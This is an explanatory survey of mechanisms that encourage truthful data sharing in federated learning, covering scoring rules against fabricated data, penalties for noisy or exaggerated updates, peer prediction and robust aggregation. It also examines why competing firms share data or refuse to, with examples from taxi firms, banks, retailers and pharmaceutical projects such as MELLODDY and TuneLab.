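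### When comparing averages rewards fabrication

A penalty on the distance between averages can encourage lying when the data don't follow a bell curve. Suppose each record is either yes or no, and everyone believes in advance that the true share of yeses is more likely to be near one half than near zero or one. If a participant has two records, both yes, its best guess of the true share under a standard version of that belief is only two-thirds, because two records are weak evidence.

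If the participant reports honestly, its average is 1, and the expected squared distance from the true share is 0.143. If it adds one fake yes and one fake no, its average is 0.75 and the expected squared distance falls to 0.039. The fake records move an extreme sample's average closer to the others' likely average.

*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) removes this incentive by having the server make that adjustment itself. When the server sees two yeses, it calculates the best guess, two-thirds, and compares that with the others' data. Lying can only make the server's guess worse, so the expected squared distance rises from 0.032 for the honest report to 0.033 for the one with invented records.

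For numerical data, the server picks a random record from the other participants and uses the participant's report to estimate what share of the others' records lie at or below that value. The participant's loss is the squared difference between this estimate and the actual share. An honest participant with 100 records, checked against 1,000 records from others, has an expected loss of at most 0.0018. With 400 records the limit falls to 0.0006, so providing more real data improves the score. The loss never reaches zero, so a payment rule has to allow for some loss even from honest participants.

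This version requires everyone to share a prior belief about what is likely, which is difficult for text or images. A simpler version needs no such prior, but honesty is then only approximately the best strategy. Clinton and colleagues tested the simpler version on questions about articles, which they converted into 768 numerical features. When one of 100 participants added 500 fake questions from a small language model to its 500 real ones, its loss rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. In a test with 1,000 flower photographs and 1,000 generated ones, the loss rose from 0.0002 to 0.0032.

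Older statistical tests also gave the fakes worse scores, so these experiments don't show that the new method is better at detecting them. The experiments also used weak generators. A more basic problem is that the theory assumes participants know nothing about the subject beyond their own records and the shared prior. Someone with a strong language model can draw on a great deal of other people's text, and may be able to invent records that match the other participants' data better than a small honest sample does.

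Honest reports also don't guarantee a fair division of the benefits. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) shows that rewards can depend on each party's relative contribution without giving anyone a reason to lie, but only under an additional assumption.

### Rivals who gain from each other's errors

So far, participants have lied only to save money. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, study competitors who also want each other's models to be bad. In the basic version, $N$ rivals estimate an average $\mu$. If $\theta_i$ is rival $i$'s final estimate, its payoff is

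$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}(\theta_j-\mu)^2 \;-\; \lambda_i(\theta_i-\mu)^2$$

The first part is the other rivals' average squared error. The second is the participant's own squared error, multiplied by how much it cares about that error.

Each rival sends a number $m_i$ to the server, which returns the average $\bar m$. A rival that adds noise to its number knows what it added and can subtract the effect, so the noise harms only the others. More noise is always better for the sender as long as the others use the shared average at all, so there is no equilibrium with a finite amount of noise.

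Dorner and colleagues fix this with a payment based on distance from the average:

$$p_i = C\,(m_i-\bar m)^2 \;-\; \frac{C}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}(m_j-\bar m)^2$$

The second term returns the other participants' penalties and makes the rule budget-balanced. It also allows for sampling error, which makes honest reports differ from the average. If everyone's data come from the same source, the two terms cancel on average and honest participants expect to pay nothing.

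Among ten rivals, adding noise of variance 100 to one report raises everyone else's expected squared error by 1, so the sender gains 1. The noise also raises the sender's penalty by $81C$ and everyone else's by $C$. After the refund, the sender pays $80C$ more, so the sender loses by adding noise if $C$ is above 1/80. With $N$ participants, $C$ has to be above $1/((N-1)^2-1)$. This assumes that participants value accuracy and money on the same scale.

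When the rivals train a model over many rounds, the server applies the same penalty to each round of updates. If the penalty rate is high enough, every participant keeps its noise below a level the designer chooses, and the model learns almost as fast as with honest updates. Halving the permitted noise requires doubling the rate. The proof assumes a loss function with a single lowest point and rivals who fix their noise levels in advance. Neural networks don't satisfy the first assumption, so the researchers tested the rule on them.

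The experiments used FeMNIST, a collection of characters handwritten by 3,597 people, and a set of tweets labelled by sentiment. A third of the participants added noise and were rewarded for raising the shared model's test loss. Without noise, the models were 86% accurate on characters and 68% on tweets.

Heavy noise raised the loss on the character data by 0.042, and a penalty rate of 0.00005 was enough to make adding it unprofitable. Even at four times that rate, 90% of honest writers paid less than 0.006 in penalties over all of training. Deterring noise on the tweet data took higher rates. At the highest rate tested, one in ten honest participants paid more than 0.034, which is substantial compared with the 0.079 of damage from moderate noise.

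A hospital that adds noise to protect patients' privacy pays the same penalty as one that wants to spoil the model, because both send the same kind of update. Secure aggregation causes another problem because it hides the individual updates that the server needs to calculate the penalties. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) points out that earlier truthful mechanisms for collaborative learning all rely on a central server to collect participants' information.

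### Why an honest outlier looks like a liar

Participants can have a reason to distort their updates even if they wish each other well. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) shows this with four participants whose data differ.

In a version of their example, four hospitals train a model with one parameter, and their preferred values for it are 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, respectively. Each hospital's loss is the squared distance between the parameter and its preferred value, except that the third hospital's loss is three times that squared distance. With honest updates, the parameter settles at 1.25 and the losses total 3.88. If the first hospital triples its updates, the parameter settles at 0.94. The first hospital's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, but the third's rises from 1.69 to 3.39 and the total rises to 4.46.

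The server can't tell which hospitals are exaggerating, because the third hospital's honest updates are identical to those of a hospital that prefers 2, has an ordinary loss and triples everything it sends.

Chakarov and colleagues charge participants for the size of their updates:

$$p_i = C\left(\|m_i\|^2 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\|m_j\|^2\right)$$

When the parameter is at 1.25, the four honest updates are proportional to 2.5, 0.5, −4.5 and 1.5. The first hospital receives $1.33C$ if it is honest and pays $48.67C$ if it triples its update, so exaggerating quickly becomes expensive. But the third hospital pays $17.33C$ even if it is honest. Dorner and colleagues' rule, which bases payments on each update's distance from the average, would charge it the same amount, because these updates average to zero and each one's distance from the average is therefore its size.

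Under the size penalty, honesty is approximately an equilibrium. A participant may still gain a little by exaggerating slightly, though this gain shrinks as more participants join. Halving the exaggeration that the rule permits means doubling $C$, which also doubles the third hospital's bill. (The paper's upper bound on payments seems to leave out this effect.)

The researchers tested the rule on FeMNIST, on tweets and on predicting the next character in Shakespeare. They divided each dataset among three participants, one of which scaled up its updates. With a high enough rate, exaggerating lowered that participant's payoff on FeMNIST and Shakespeare. On the tweets, exaggerating had gained it little to begin with. The rule also worked with federated averaging, but the tests were small, with only three participants and one of them exaggerating.

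Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that people with unusual data may refuse to join, although their data could be crucial to a model that works for everyone. They recommend low penalties and would use their mechanism only with firms, because an unlucky individual could face large charges. For hospitals whose patients differ, the risk of losing unusual data seems serious enough to rule out a simple distance penalty, unless the server can first group hospitals with similar data.

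### Scoring reports by how well they predict others

These penalties resemble *peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005 to encourage honest ratings on online platforms. Peer prediction scores each report by how well it predicts another participant's report, so scoring doesn't require knowing the truth.

Suppose two hospitals label the same scans, half of which show a tumour. Each hospital is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Before seeing any labels, the server gives the second hospital a 50% chance of saying "tumour". If the first hospital says "tumour", the server raises this to 68%, because the two labels match when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%). To score the first hospital, the server divides the updated probability of the second hospital's actual label by the original 50%, then takes the logarithm.

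If the second hospital is honest, the first expects to score 0.07 per scan by reporting honestly and −0.21 by reversing its labels. But if both report "tumour" every time, each scores 0.31 per scan without looking at any. This is also an equilibrium, and its score is more than four times the honest one. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) adds that the method fails if a participant's information doesn't help to predict its peer's report. A constant answer then scores at least as well as honesty.

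Later methods use several tasks to remove the reward for always giving the same answer. The server could score two hospitals by how often their labels agree on the same scan, minus how often they agree on different scans. Honest hospitals then score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18, while two hospitals that always say "tumour" score 1 − 1 = 0. *Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2026) calls a mechanism *informed-truthful* if no strategy scores higher than honesty and only strategies that use real information can match it. For example, two hospitals that both swap the labels still use real information and score the same as honest ones.

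*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* applies this idea to model updates. Each parameter is a task, and each participant reports whether to raise or lower it. Participants that really train should agree with one another more often than chance, whereas those that submit random updates should not.

These methods assume that tasks look alike in advance. If the hospitals can see file numbers, they could agree to say "tumour" whenever the number is even. Their answers would always match on the same scan and match half the time on different ones, giving a score of 0.50, well above the 0.18 for honest answers. Participants could do the same by agreeing on an invented update, and someone with two accounts could do it alone.

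*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores each language model's answer by how much seeing it improves separate judges' predictions of the other participants' answers. The paper proves that no equilibrium gives a participant a higher payoff than the honest one does.

Experiments with people give mixed evidence on peer prediction. Dorner and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which it produced forecasts about as accurate as scoring against real outcomes. They also cite a 2014 experiment in which human raters settled on dishonest strategies even though an honest equilibrium existed. Distance penalties have a similar weakness, because a coalition large enough to move the average reduces its own penalties.

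### Participants that payments don't deter

All these mechanisms assume that participants are *rational*, meaning they weigh payments against what they gain by lying. A malicious participant may be willing to lose money to do harm.

In the example with ten rivals, suppose the server sets $C$ at 1/40, twice the minimum, so that each unit of harm to rivals costs the sender 2. This deters everyone who values that harm at less than 2. But a saboteur who values it at 5 gains 3 on every unit, so it wants to add as much noise as possible. The server could raise $C$, but this would also increase the random payments among honest participants, and no rate would deter someone who can disappear without paying.

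The problem is worse if the server can't use money. Dorner and colleagues also propose a version in which the server adds noise to the estimate it returns to a suspicious participant, much as Chen and colleagues' server does. This doesn't harm a participant that plans to ignore the estimate, so that participant can send unlimited noise itself. The researchers missed this case in their original theorem and found the mistake while using a language model to formalise their results in Lean, a computer proof checker. The corrected theorem applies only to participants that give the shared estimate at least some weight.

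### Limiting the damage

*Robust aggregation* limits how much any one update can change the model, whatever the sender's motives. One method takes the median of the updates for each parameter. If five participants send 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 50, the average is 10.3 but the median is 0.4. Krum keeps the update closest to the others. FLTrust gives more weight to updates that resemble one the server computes from its own small, trusted dataset.

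Limiting the damage can be useful even against rational rivals. Dorner and colleagues calculate the effect of capping the noise rivals can add, perhaps because the server would reject anything larger. Suppose there are ten rivals, each with a squared error of 1 when working alone, and the noise variance is capped at 1. They all add the maximum, but their errors still fall to 0.18, compared with 0.10 if everyone were honest. However, the median didn't remove the incentive to cheat in their FeMNIST test, because participants could do as much damage as before by adding more noise. Adding the penalty removed that incentive.

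This protection harms honest participants with unusual data. In the four-hospital example, the median stops the first hospital from gaining by tripling its updates, but the parameter settles at 0.75. The third hospital's loss rises to 4.69 and total losses to 5.38, more than the 4.46 that would result from the exaggeration under ordinary averaging. This happens because the median doesn't account for how much more the third hospital has at stake. Krum would have a similar effect, because it would rarely choose the update of the only hospital that treats a rare disease.

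### Combining filters and payments

*CoSIFL* (Xie, Zhang and Yin, 2025) combines payments with a filter. Participants test each new shared model on some of their own data and raise an alarm if it does much worse than their local model. The server compares the accuracy of models from participants that raised an alarm with the accuracy of models from the rest, then decides which group to trust. It may go back to the previous shared model. It bans repeat offenders but gives them a chance to return.

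Participants divide a fixed reward $R$. Participant $k$ receives

$$\frac{\alpha_k\,\gamma_k\,B_k}{\sum_j \alpha_j\,\gamma_j\,B_j}\,R$$

where $B_k$ is the amount of data it uses in each training step, $\gamma_k$ is the reliability of its alarms and $\alpha_k$ is how closely its data resemble everybody else's. A hospital whose data differ by half the maximum the server tolerates has an $\alpha_k$ of 0.75. At 90% of the maximum it is 0.19, so the second hospital earns about a quarter as much for the same work. The formula also rewards quantity, so unless the server can verify $B_k$, a participant can gain by overstating it.

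The payments and the filter have separate guarantees. Xie and colleagues argue that participants who want the reward reach a unique equilibrium in how much data they use. They also show that the model ends up close to the best one, with an error that depends on privacy noise and differences between participants' data. This result assumes that fewer than half of the participants are malicious and that the filter excludes their updates. It doesn't show that the payments would make a malicious participant behave.

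The researchers tested CoSIFL on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and on CIFAR-10, with 10 or 50 participants. They used three settings, in which 10%, 40% and 80% of participants were malicious. CoSIFL did better than the other defences in all three, while Krum and the median failed completely at 80%. The data were also more uneven in the settings with more malicious participants, so the tests don't separate the two effects. In another test, one of the ten participants was malicious, and the server used no defence for the first ten rounds. After the researchers switched CoSIFL on, the model recovered to about 90% accuracy by round 50.

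Xie and colleagues also report that the server's average cost fell from 35,000 with ten participants to 3,509 with 100. Both figures come to about 350,000 when multiplied by the number of participants, so the fall may only reflect dividing the same total among more participants. A more informative comparison is with other payment schemes, the cheapest of which cost 43% more with ten participants and nearly six times as much with 100.

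The success with 80% malicious participants is outside the theoretical guarantee, which stops at half. It also depends on the server having reliable accuracy figures. If participants measure accuracy on their own private data, a malicious majority could claim that its models are the best.

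## Sharing a model with market rivals

A firm may refuse to join a federation even if its own model would improve, its data cost nothing to supply and everyone is honest. Rivals whose models improve more can cut prices or win over its customers. In the setting Dorner and colleagues study, competitors send false updates for a similar reason, but a firm can also protect its position by staying out. Joining is therefore individually rational only if it is at least as profitable as competing with its own model against rivals using theirs.

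### Two taxi firms

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, use the example of taxi firms that learn from trip data how to schedule their drivers. A firm with $n$ units of data has a cost per kilometre of

$$c(n) = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

where $a$ is the cost with a perfect model and a higher $\beta$ means an easier learning task. A better model could also improve the service instead of lowering its cost, and the mathematics would be the same.

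If firm $i$ supplies $q_i$ kilometres and its rival $q_j$, firm $i$ can charge $1 - q_i - \gamma q_j$. The number $\gamma$ measures how similar the services are. At 0 the firms don't affect each other, and near 1 passengers hardly care which firm they use. When each firm chooses how much to supply, its profit is

$$\Pi_i = \left(\frac{2-\gamma-2c_i+\gamma c_j}{4-\gamma^2}\right)^2$$

so a firm gains when its own cost falls and loses when its rival's does.

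Suppose the cost in dollars is $0.40 + 0.12/n$, the larger firm has 3 units of data and the smaller has 1. Alone, their costs are 44 and 52 cents. If they pool their data, both have a cost of 43 cents. With quantities in millions of kilometres, their profits in thousands of dollars are:

| Similarity | Larger firm alone | Larger firm sharing | Smaller firm alone | Smaller firm sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
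| $\gamma = 0.2$ | 66.9 | 67.1 | 45.9 | 67.1 |
| $\gamma = 0.8$ | 48.0 | 41.4 | 23.2 | 41.4 |

The smaller firm always wants to share. The larger one agrees only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.22. In general, firm $i$ gains from sharing if

$$(2-\gamma)(c_i - c_{\text{pooled}}) > \gamma\,(c_j - c_i)$$

The left side reflects what the firm saves, and the right side reflects the cost advantage it gives up. Here the larger firm saves 1 cent and gives up an 8-cent advantage.

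When firms compete on quantity, those with equal amounts of data gain from sharing however similar their services are, because neither has a data advantage to lose. When $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, a firm wants to share only if its rival holds at least 39% of their combined data. At $\gamma = 0.2$, the threshold is 24%. A harder task also makes sharing more attractive, but the effect is smaller. With $\beta = 0.5$, the 39% threshold falls to 37%. Firms that compete on price are less willing to share than those that compete on quantity, though in the taxi example this only lowers the limit on $\gamma$ from 0.222 to 0.217.

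At $\gamma = 0.8$, the larger firm refuses to share, even though sharing would raise the firms' combined profit by about $11,700 and benefit passengers by about $12,300. Both firms would be better off if the smaller one paid the larger one any amount between $6,500 and $18,200 to share.

Tsoy and Konstantinov let the firms bargain over how much data each one shares, but don't consider such payments. In the example, the smaller firm would share all its data and the larger about 5%. Both would gain, but their combined profit would rise by only about $3,000, so a payment would work much better.

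In simulated markets with several firms, the firm with the most data proposed groups first. The groups were smaller when products were more similar or the task was easier.

These results assume that people travel more when taxis are cheaper. An appendix covers the case where passengers spend a fixed amount on taxis and the services are identical. In that case, sharing never raises the profit of the firm with more data, because better models only move customers from one firm to another.

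### Keeping market shares within limits

Wu and Yu (2021), in *MarS-FL*, look at market share instead of profit. They call a market δ-stable if no firm's share falls by more than $\delta$ after the firms train together. Loyal customers stay where they are. Customers who are willing to switch, and any new ones, divide among the firms according to how much each firm's model has improved. To stay within the limit, firm $i$ needs at least this fraction of the total improvement:

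$$Q_i^{\min} = \frac{MS_i - \delta - \hat r_i}{f}$$

Here $MS_i$ is the firm's old market share, $\hat r_i$ is the share of the new market made up of its loyal customers, and $f$ is the share made up of customers choosing afresh. If the result is negative, the firm needs no improvement.

Suppose two banks have 80% and 20% of a market that isn't growing, four in five customers are loyal, and neither bank will accept losing more than 2 percentage points of market share. The larger bank needs (0.80 − 0.02 − 0.64) ÷ 0.20 = 70% of the improvement, and the smaller needs 10%. The remaining 20% can go to either bank, and Wu and Yu use its size to measure how "friendly" a market is to federated learning. If the larger bank got only 10% of the improvement, like the larger taxi firm, its market share would fall to 66%.

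The server would therefore have to give the smaller bank a worse model, as it does to small contributors under accuracy shaping. It would also need figures for every firm's market share and customer loyalty, and for how many customers will enter or leave the market.

Wu and Yu tested the idea only with calculations and trained no models. They found that federated learning was viable in a wide range of markets, but they assumed that all firms had equally loyal customers. Under that assumption, dividing the improvement in proportion to market share always keeps the shares constant. The calculations were therefore bound to find a workable division, and Wu and Yu didn't show that training could produce it.

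The customers also behave oddly, responding to how much a model has improved rather than how good it is, so a bank with an excellent model can lose them to one whose model has gone from terrible to poor. The paper argues that every firm does best by contributing all its data, but the proof assumes that the data doesn't improve rivals' models, which leaves out a firm's main reason for refusing to contribute.

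### Keeping data away from rivals

*FedCompetitors* (Tan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) lets rivals join the same federation without helping one another. Suppose hospitals A and C compete, and B is in another city. If B's model learns from A and C's model learns from B, then A has indirectly helped C. The server prevents this by allowing only one of the two connections. It considers participants in order of how useful their data are to others, gives each one its most helpful partners first, and rejects any connection that would create a route between rivals.

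The server relies on participants to report who competes with whom, and it trains an additional network to estimate whose data would help whom. A hospital could falsely name another as a rival, but it would then lose access to that hospital's data.

The method guarantees that no participant's data reach a rival's model through any chain of partners, but the server may not find the best set of connections. If every participant competes with every other, nobody can share anything, so the method would not help the two taxi firms.

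In a test on CIFAR-10 with ten participants, each pair had a 20% chance of being rivals. The models averaged 91.3% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for participants training alone and 87.8% for the best alternative method.

Tan and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care using records from ten American hospitals, with rivalries assumed for the test. All ten hospitals got better predictions than they would have alone, but the gains varied widely, even between the two hospitals with two rivals each. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, one hospital's score rose from 68.9 to 69.2 and the other's from 76.5 to 85.9. The largest gains were at small hospitals with about 100 patients each. Over 90% of patients in the data survived, so these hospitals probably had only a handful of deaths to predict, and their scores are very uncertain.

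### Letting the stronger firm stay ahead

In Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan (2024), in *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System*, two firms sell access to models that differ only in quality. Customers vary in how much they will pay for quality. If the better model has quality $q_h$ and the worse one $q_l$, the firms' revenues are

$$U_h = \frac{4q_h^2(q_h-q_l)}{(4q_h-q_l)^2}, \qquad U_l = \frac{q_l\,q_h(q_h-q_l)}{(4q_h-q_l)^2}$$

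When the qualities are equal, both firms earn zero revenue because they compete on price and undercut each other until the price reaches zero. Full sharing leads to this result because it removes the only difference between their products. Equal taxi firms, by contrast, can gain from sharing because they limit how much they supply, which keeps fares above cost.

For example, suppose there are a million customers, and the most they would pay for a perfect model is spread evenly from nothing to a dollar. The firms start with qualities of 0.8 and 0.4, and a model trained on both firms' data would reach 0.9. The revenues, in thousands of dollars, are:

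| | Stronger firm's quality | Weaker firm's quality | Stronger firm's revenue | Weaker firm's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.80 | 0.40 | 131 | 16.3 |
| Full sharing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the weaker firm shares | 0.90 | 0.40 | 158 | 17.6 |
| Defection-free scheme | 0.90 | 0.42 | 153 | 18.0 |

The weaker firm gains by helping the stronger one because a wider gap in quality reduces price competition. The defection-free scheme also helps the weaker firm a little. In each round the stronger firm improves first, and the scheme then calculates how far the weaker firm can improve without reducing the stronger firm's revenue below the previous round's level. The weaker firm stops improving at the *Nash bargaining solution*, the pair of qualities that maximises the product of the two firms' gains. In the example, this outcome is very close to one-sided sharing, and the weaker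 firm's customers get a model hardly better than before.

Werner and colleagues prove that neither firm's revenue falls in any round if the firms improve at suitable speeds, and that the process reaches the bargaining solution unless the weaker firm's model is already too good. The proofs assume a simple kind of loss function. Each firm also has to know the other's model quality and how revenue depends on quality, and both have to exchange information honestly.

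A firm may still have a reason to leave even if sharing causes it no loss. Once the stronger firm has learned all it can, it would earn more by refusing to help in return (158 in the table).

The experiments used handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images for each firm. One firm had mostly lower digits and the other mostly higher ones. Both firms' revenues rose, but the researchers calculated them from the formulas. The test therefore shows that the training method works, but not that real customers would behave this way.

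### Sharing data against a larger rival

A dominant competitor can make smaller firms more willing to share. In *Coopetition Against an Amazon*, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2020) study two retailers who each know something about a shopper's tastes. The shopper buys only the right product and, if several retailers offer it, chooses one of them at random.

Suppose that, out of 100 shoppers, both retailers would guess right for 56, only the first for 14, only the second for 25 and neither for 5. By combining their data, they could work out what all 100 want. Their expected sales are:

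| | First retailer | Second retailer |
|---|---|---|
| No giant, no sharing | 42 | 53 |
| No giant, full sharing | 50 | 50 |
| No giant, sharing only about the last 5 shoppers | 44.5 | 55.5 |
| Giant, no sharing | 25.7 | 31.2 |
| Giant, full sharing | 33.3 | 33.3 |

When two retailers compete only with each other, the second refuses full sharing, but both gain by sharing information about shoppers neither understands. If a giant that knows every shopper's tastes enters the market, full sharing benefits both retailers.

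This happens because sharing what it knows about a shopper now raises the two retailers' combined chance of making the sale, at the giant's expense. Without the giant, a retailer that alone understood the shopper was certain to make the sale, and telling the other retailer only split that sale between them. With the giant present, the first retailer has a one-half chance, and telling the other gives each a one-third chance, or two-thirds combined.

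Full sharing may still hurt a retailer that starts with much better data. The paper therefore uses a *mediator*, a trusted go-between that collects both retailers' data and recommends a product to each. If one retailer would make more than a third of all sales without sharing, the mediator always recommends the right product to that retailer. It recommends the right product to the other only as often as it can without making the first worse off.

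The mediator must know what each retailer would earn without sharing. If it does, and the combined data reveal every shopper's tastes, the rule maximises the two retailers' total sales. The rule is also individually rational, and following its recommendations is an equilibrium. If the data leave some tastes uncertain, simple versions of the rule are only approximately optimal, and a giant competitor can sometimes make sharing less attractive.

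Gradwohl and Tennenholtz assume that retailers give the mediator their true data. They argue that a cloud company acting as mediator may already hold the data, and that a retailer who gets bad recommendations can leave. They offer proofs and examples but no experiments.

### What ten drug companies gained

In the MELLODDY project, which ran from 2019 to 2022, ten rival drug companies trained AI tools jointly without revealing their data. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) reports that they were the first to do so. The ten included AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, and academics and technology companies such as Nvidia also took part.

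The companies trained one model to predict the results of many laboratory tests on a molecule. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that even information about which companies had similar molecules was too sensitive to share. The first year involved more than 60 million data points, according to *Don't Overweight Weights*. The project eventually used over 2.6 billion measurements of more than 21 million compounds.

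*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports modest improvements for all ten companies. On a measure of progress towards a perfect score, the models improved by 4% at classifying molecules and 2% at predicting numerical results. If this means closing 4% of the gap to a perfect score, a model that scored 0.70 out of 1 would rise to about 0.71. A measure of how widely the models could make confident predictions rose by a median of 12%.

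The gains were also uneven. Andrew Buchanan, formerly a principal scientist at AstraZeneca, told Amsen that companies that contributed a lot of data didn't gain much, while those that contributed a little gained more. This is one person's summary, without figures for each company, but it is what one would expect if extra data help less once a company has plenty.

In the taxi model, the companies with the most data might have refused to join. They may have joined MELLODDY partly to learn about the technology. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca described the project to Amsen as an experiment for that purpose.

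The shared model probably also had little effect on competition between finished drugs. Aled Edwards, who heads the Structural Genomics Consortium, told Amsen that inventing a medicine takes 10 to 20 years on average and that AI tools might shorten the first year to six months. A rival with a slightly better model for early research is therefore much less of a threat to a drug company than a rival that can cut its fares immediately is to a taxi firm.

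Drug companies have shared other information at this early stage. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* describes eTRANSAFE, a project in which companies shared over 10,000 drug-safety studies. But *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* notes that companies are often unwilling to share their compound libraries, even when the compounds have failed.

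### Access in return for training

Eli Lilly launched TuneLab in September 2025 to give selected biotechnology companies access to its drug-discovery models (Buntz, *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs*, 2025). In its announcement, summarised in DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Lilly Launches AI Drug-Discovery Platform for Biotech Partners*, Lilly put the cost of obtaining the underlying data at over $1 billion. In return for access, partners contribute training data through federated learning on a platform hosted by a third party.

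Drug Discovery News reports that TuneLab started with 18 models, and that selected partners get free access with no intellectual property requirements. The arrangement is a barter in which Lilly gets stronger models in exchange. Lilly announced no price per record and no formula for giving better models to partners that contribute more.

Lilly instead selects who can join TuneLab. About a dozen start-ups had joined at launch, according to BioPharma Dive. By April 2026, TuneLab had received more than 600 applications and accepted about 50. Its head, Aliza Apple, told Amsen that TuneLab interviews applicants to assess the rigor of their science and whether the platform suits their needs. Amsen presents this as a way to avoid unbalanced participation.

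Lilly chooses both its TuneLab partners and the models it shares, and a start-up working on a few molecules is hardly a close rival. This helps explain why Lilly offers to share even though it has the most data, which at first seems to contradict the taxi model. Small partners may also have unusual data that Lilly lacks, and Engkvist considers the diversity of data, not just the amount, to be a bottleneck.

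Some partners have separate agreements. Goodwin (2025), a law firm that advised the biotechnology company insitro, describes a deal in which insitro and Lilly develop models together. Both companies and their partners can use the results, including through TuneLab.

Larger drug companies are also working together again. Five are testing federated learning on antibodies and similar drugs in a pilot called FAITE. Another group, the AI Structural Biology Network, plans to train OpenFold3, an open-source model that predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together. Members train the model on their private structures and get one trained on more drug-like molecules in return. According to Amsen, the public tool will improve for everyone, so rivals outside the network could benefit without contributing. The members seem to think a better tool is worth helping those rivals, or that outsiders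 will gain less because the model has not been trained on molecules like the outsiders' own.

Banks may find this harder. In Wu and Yu's example, large banks hesitate to train a credit-scoring model with smaller banks because they fear losing customers to them. The model would directly affect which loans each bank offers and at what price. Tsoy and Konstantinov cite a financial collaboration between WeBank, a bank, and Swiss Re, a reinsurer, but these two companies mostly sell different things.

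### Why selection and contracts come first

The formal rules need information that rivals would be reluctant to give a server. MarS-FL requires figures on customer loyalty, and the defection-free scheme requires a formula for each firm's revenue. A company choosing partners, by contrast, only has to judge roughly how closely each one competes with it. In the taxi example, choosing a partner with $\gamma = 0.2$ instead of 0.8 solves the problem without payments.

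Selecting participants also helps with quality. A federation of 50 known companies can interview its members and inspect their methods, which is easier than designing a payment that makes anonymous participants honest. Buchanan points out that companies sharing data also have to agree on a data standard. They need one whatever the payment formula, because payments can't make incompatible laboratory tests comparable.

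Contracts can cover risks unrelated to accuracy, including legal liability, which Shapley values don't assign. Goodwin's *Forces of Law 2026* (2026) describes shared-model platforms as a distinct type of agreement, in which companies provide training on their proprietary data in exchange for access. In its discussion of model licences, it warns that if a developer had no right to use some of its training data, a customer's drug-development decisions and regulatory submissions may be compromised. It therefore treats warranties about the data, and liability if they are wrong, as among the most important terms.

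The gains may also be too small to justify a complicated rule. If a federation improves a large company's model by 4%, arguing over how to divide the credit could easily cost more than the improvement is worth.

However, selection doesn't solve MELLODDY's problem, because excluding companies with little data would also lose any unusual molecules they have. A simple way to share the gains would be for small contributors to pay large ones a fixed joining fee. The companies could negotiate the fee in advance without measuring anyone's contribution precisely, just as the two taxi firms could agree on any payment between $6,500 and $18,200.

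Engkvist suggests that companies instead generate new data together and publish them. His company is part of Ligand-AI, a project led by Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium that is measuring how proteins interact with billions of small molecules. Members don't have to reveal their existing data or agree on who may use the resulting models. But anyone can use the results, so each company has a reason to free-ride.
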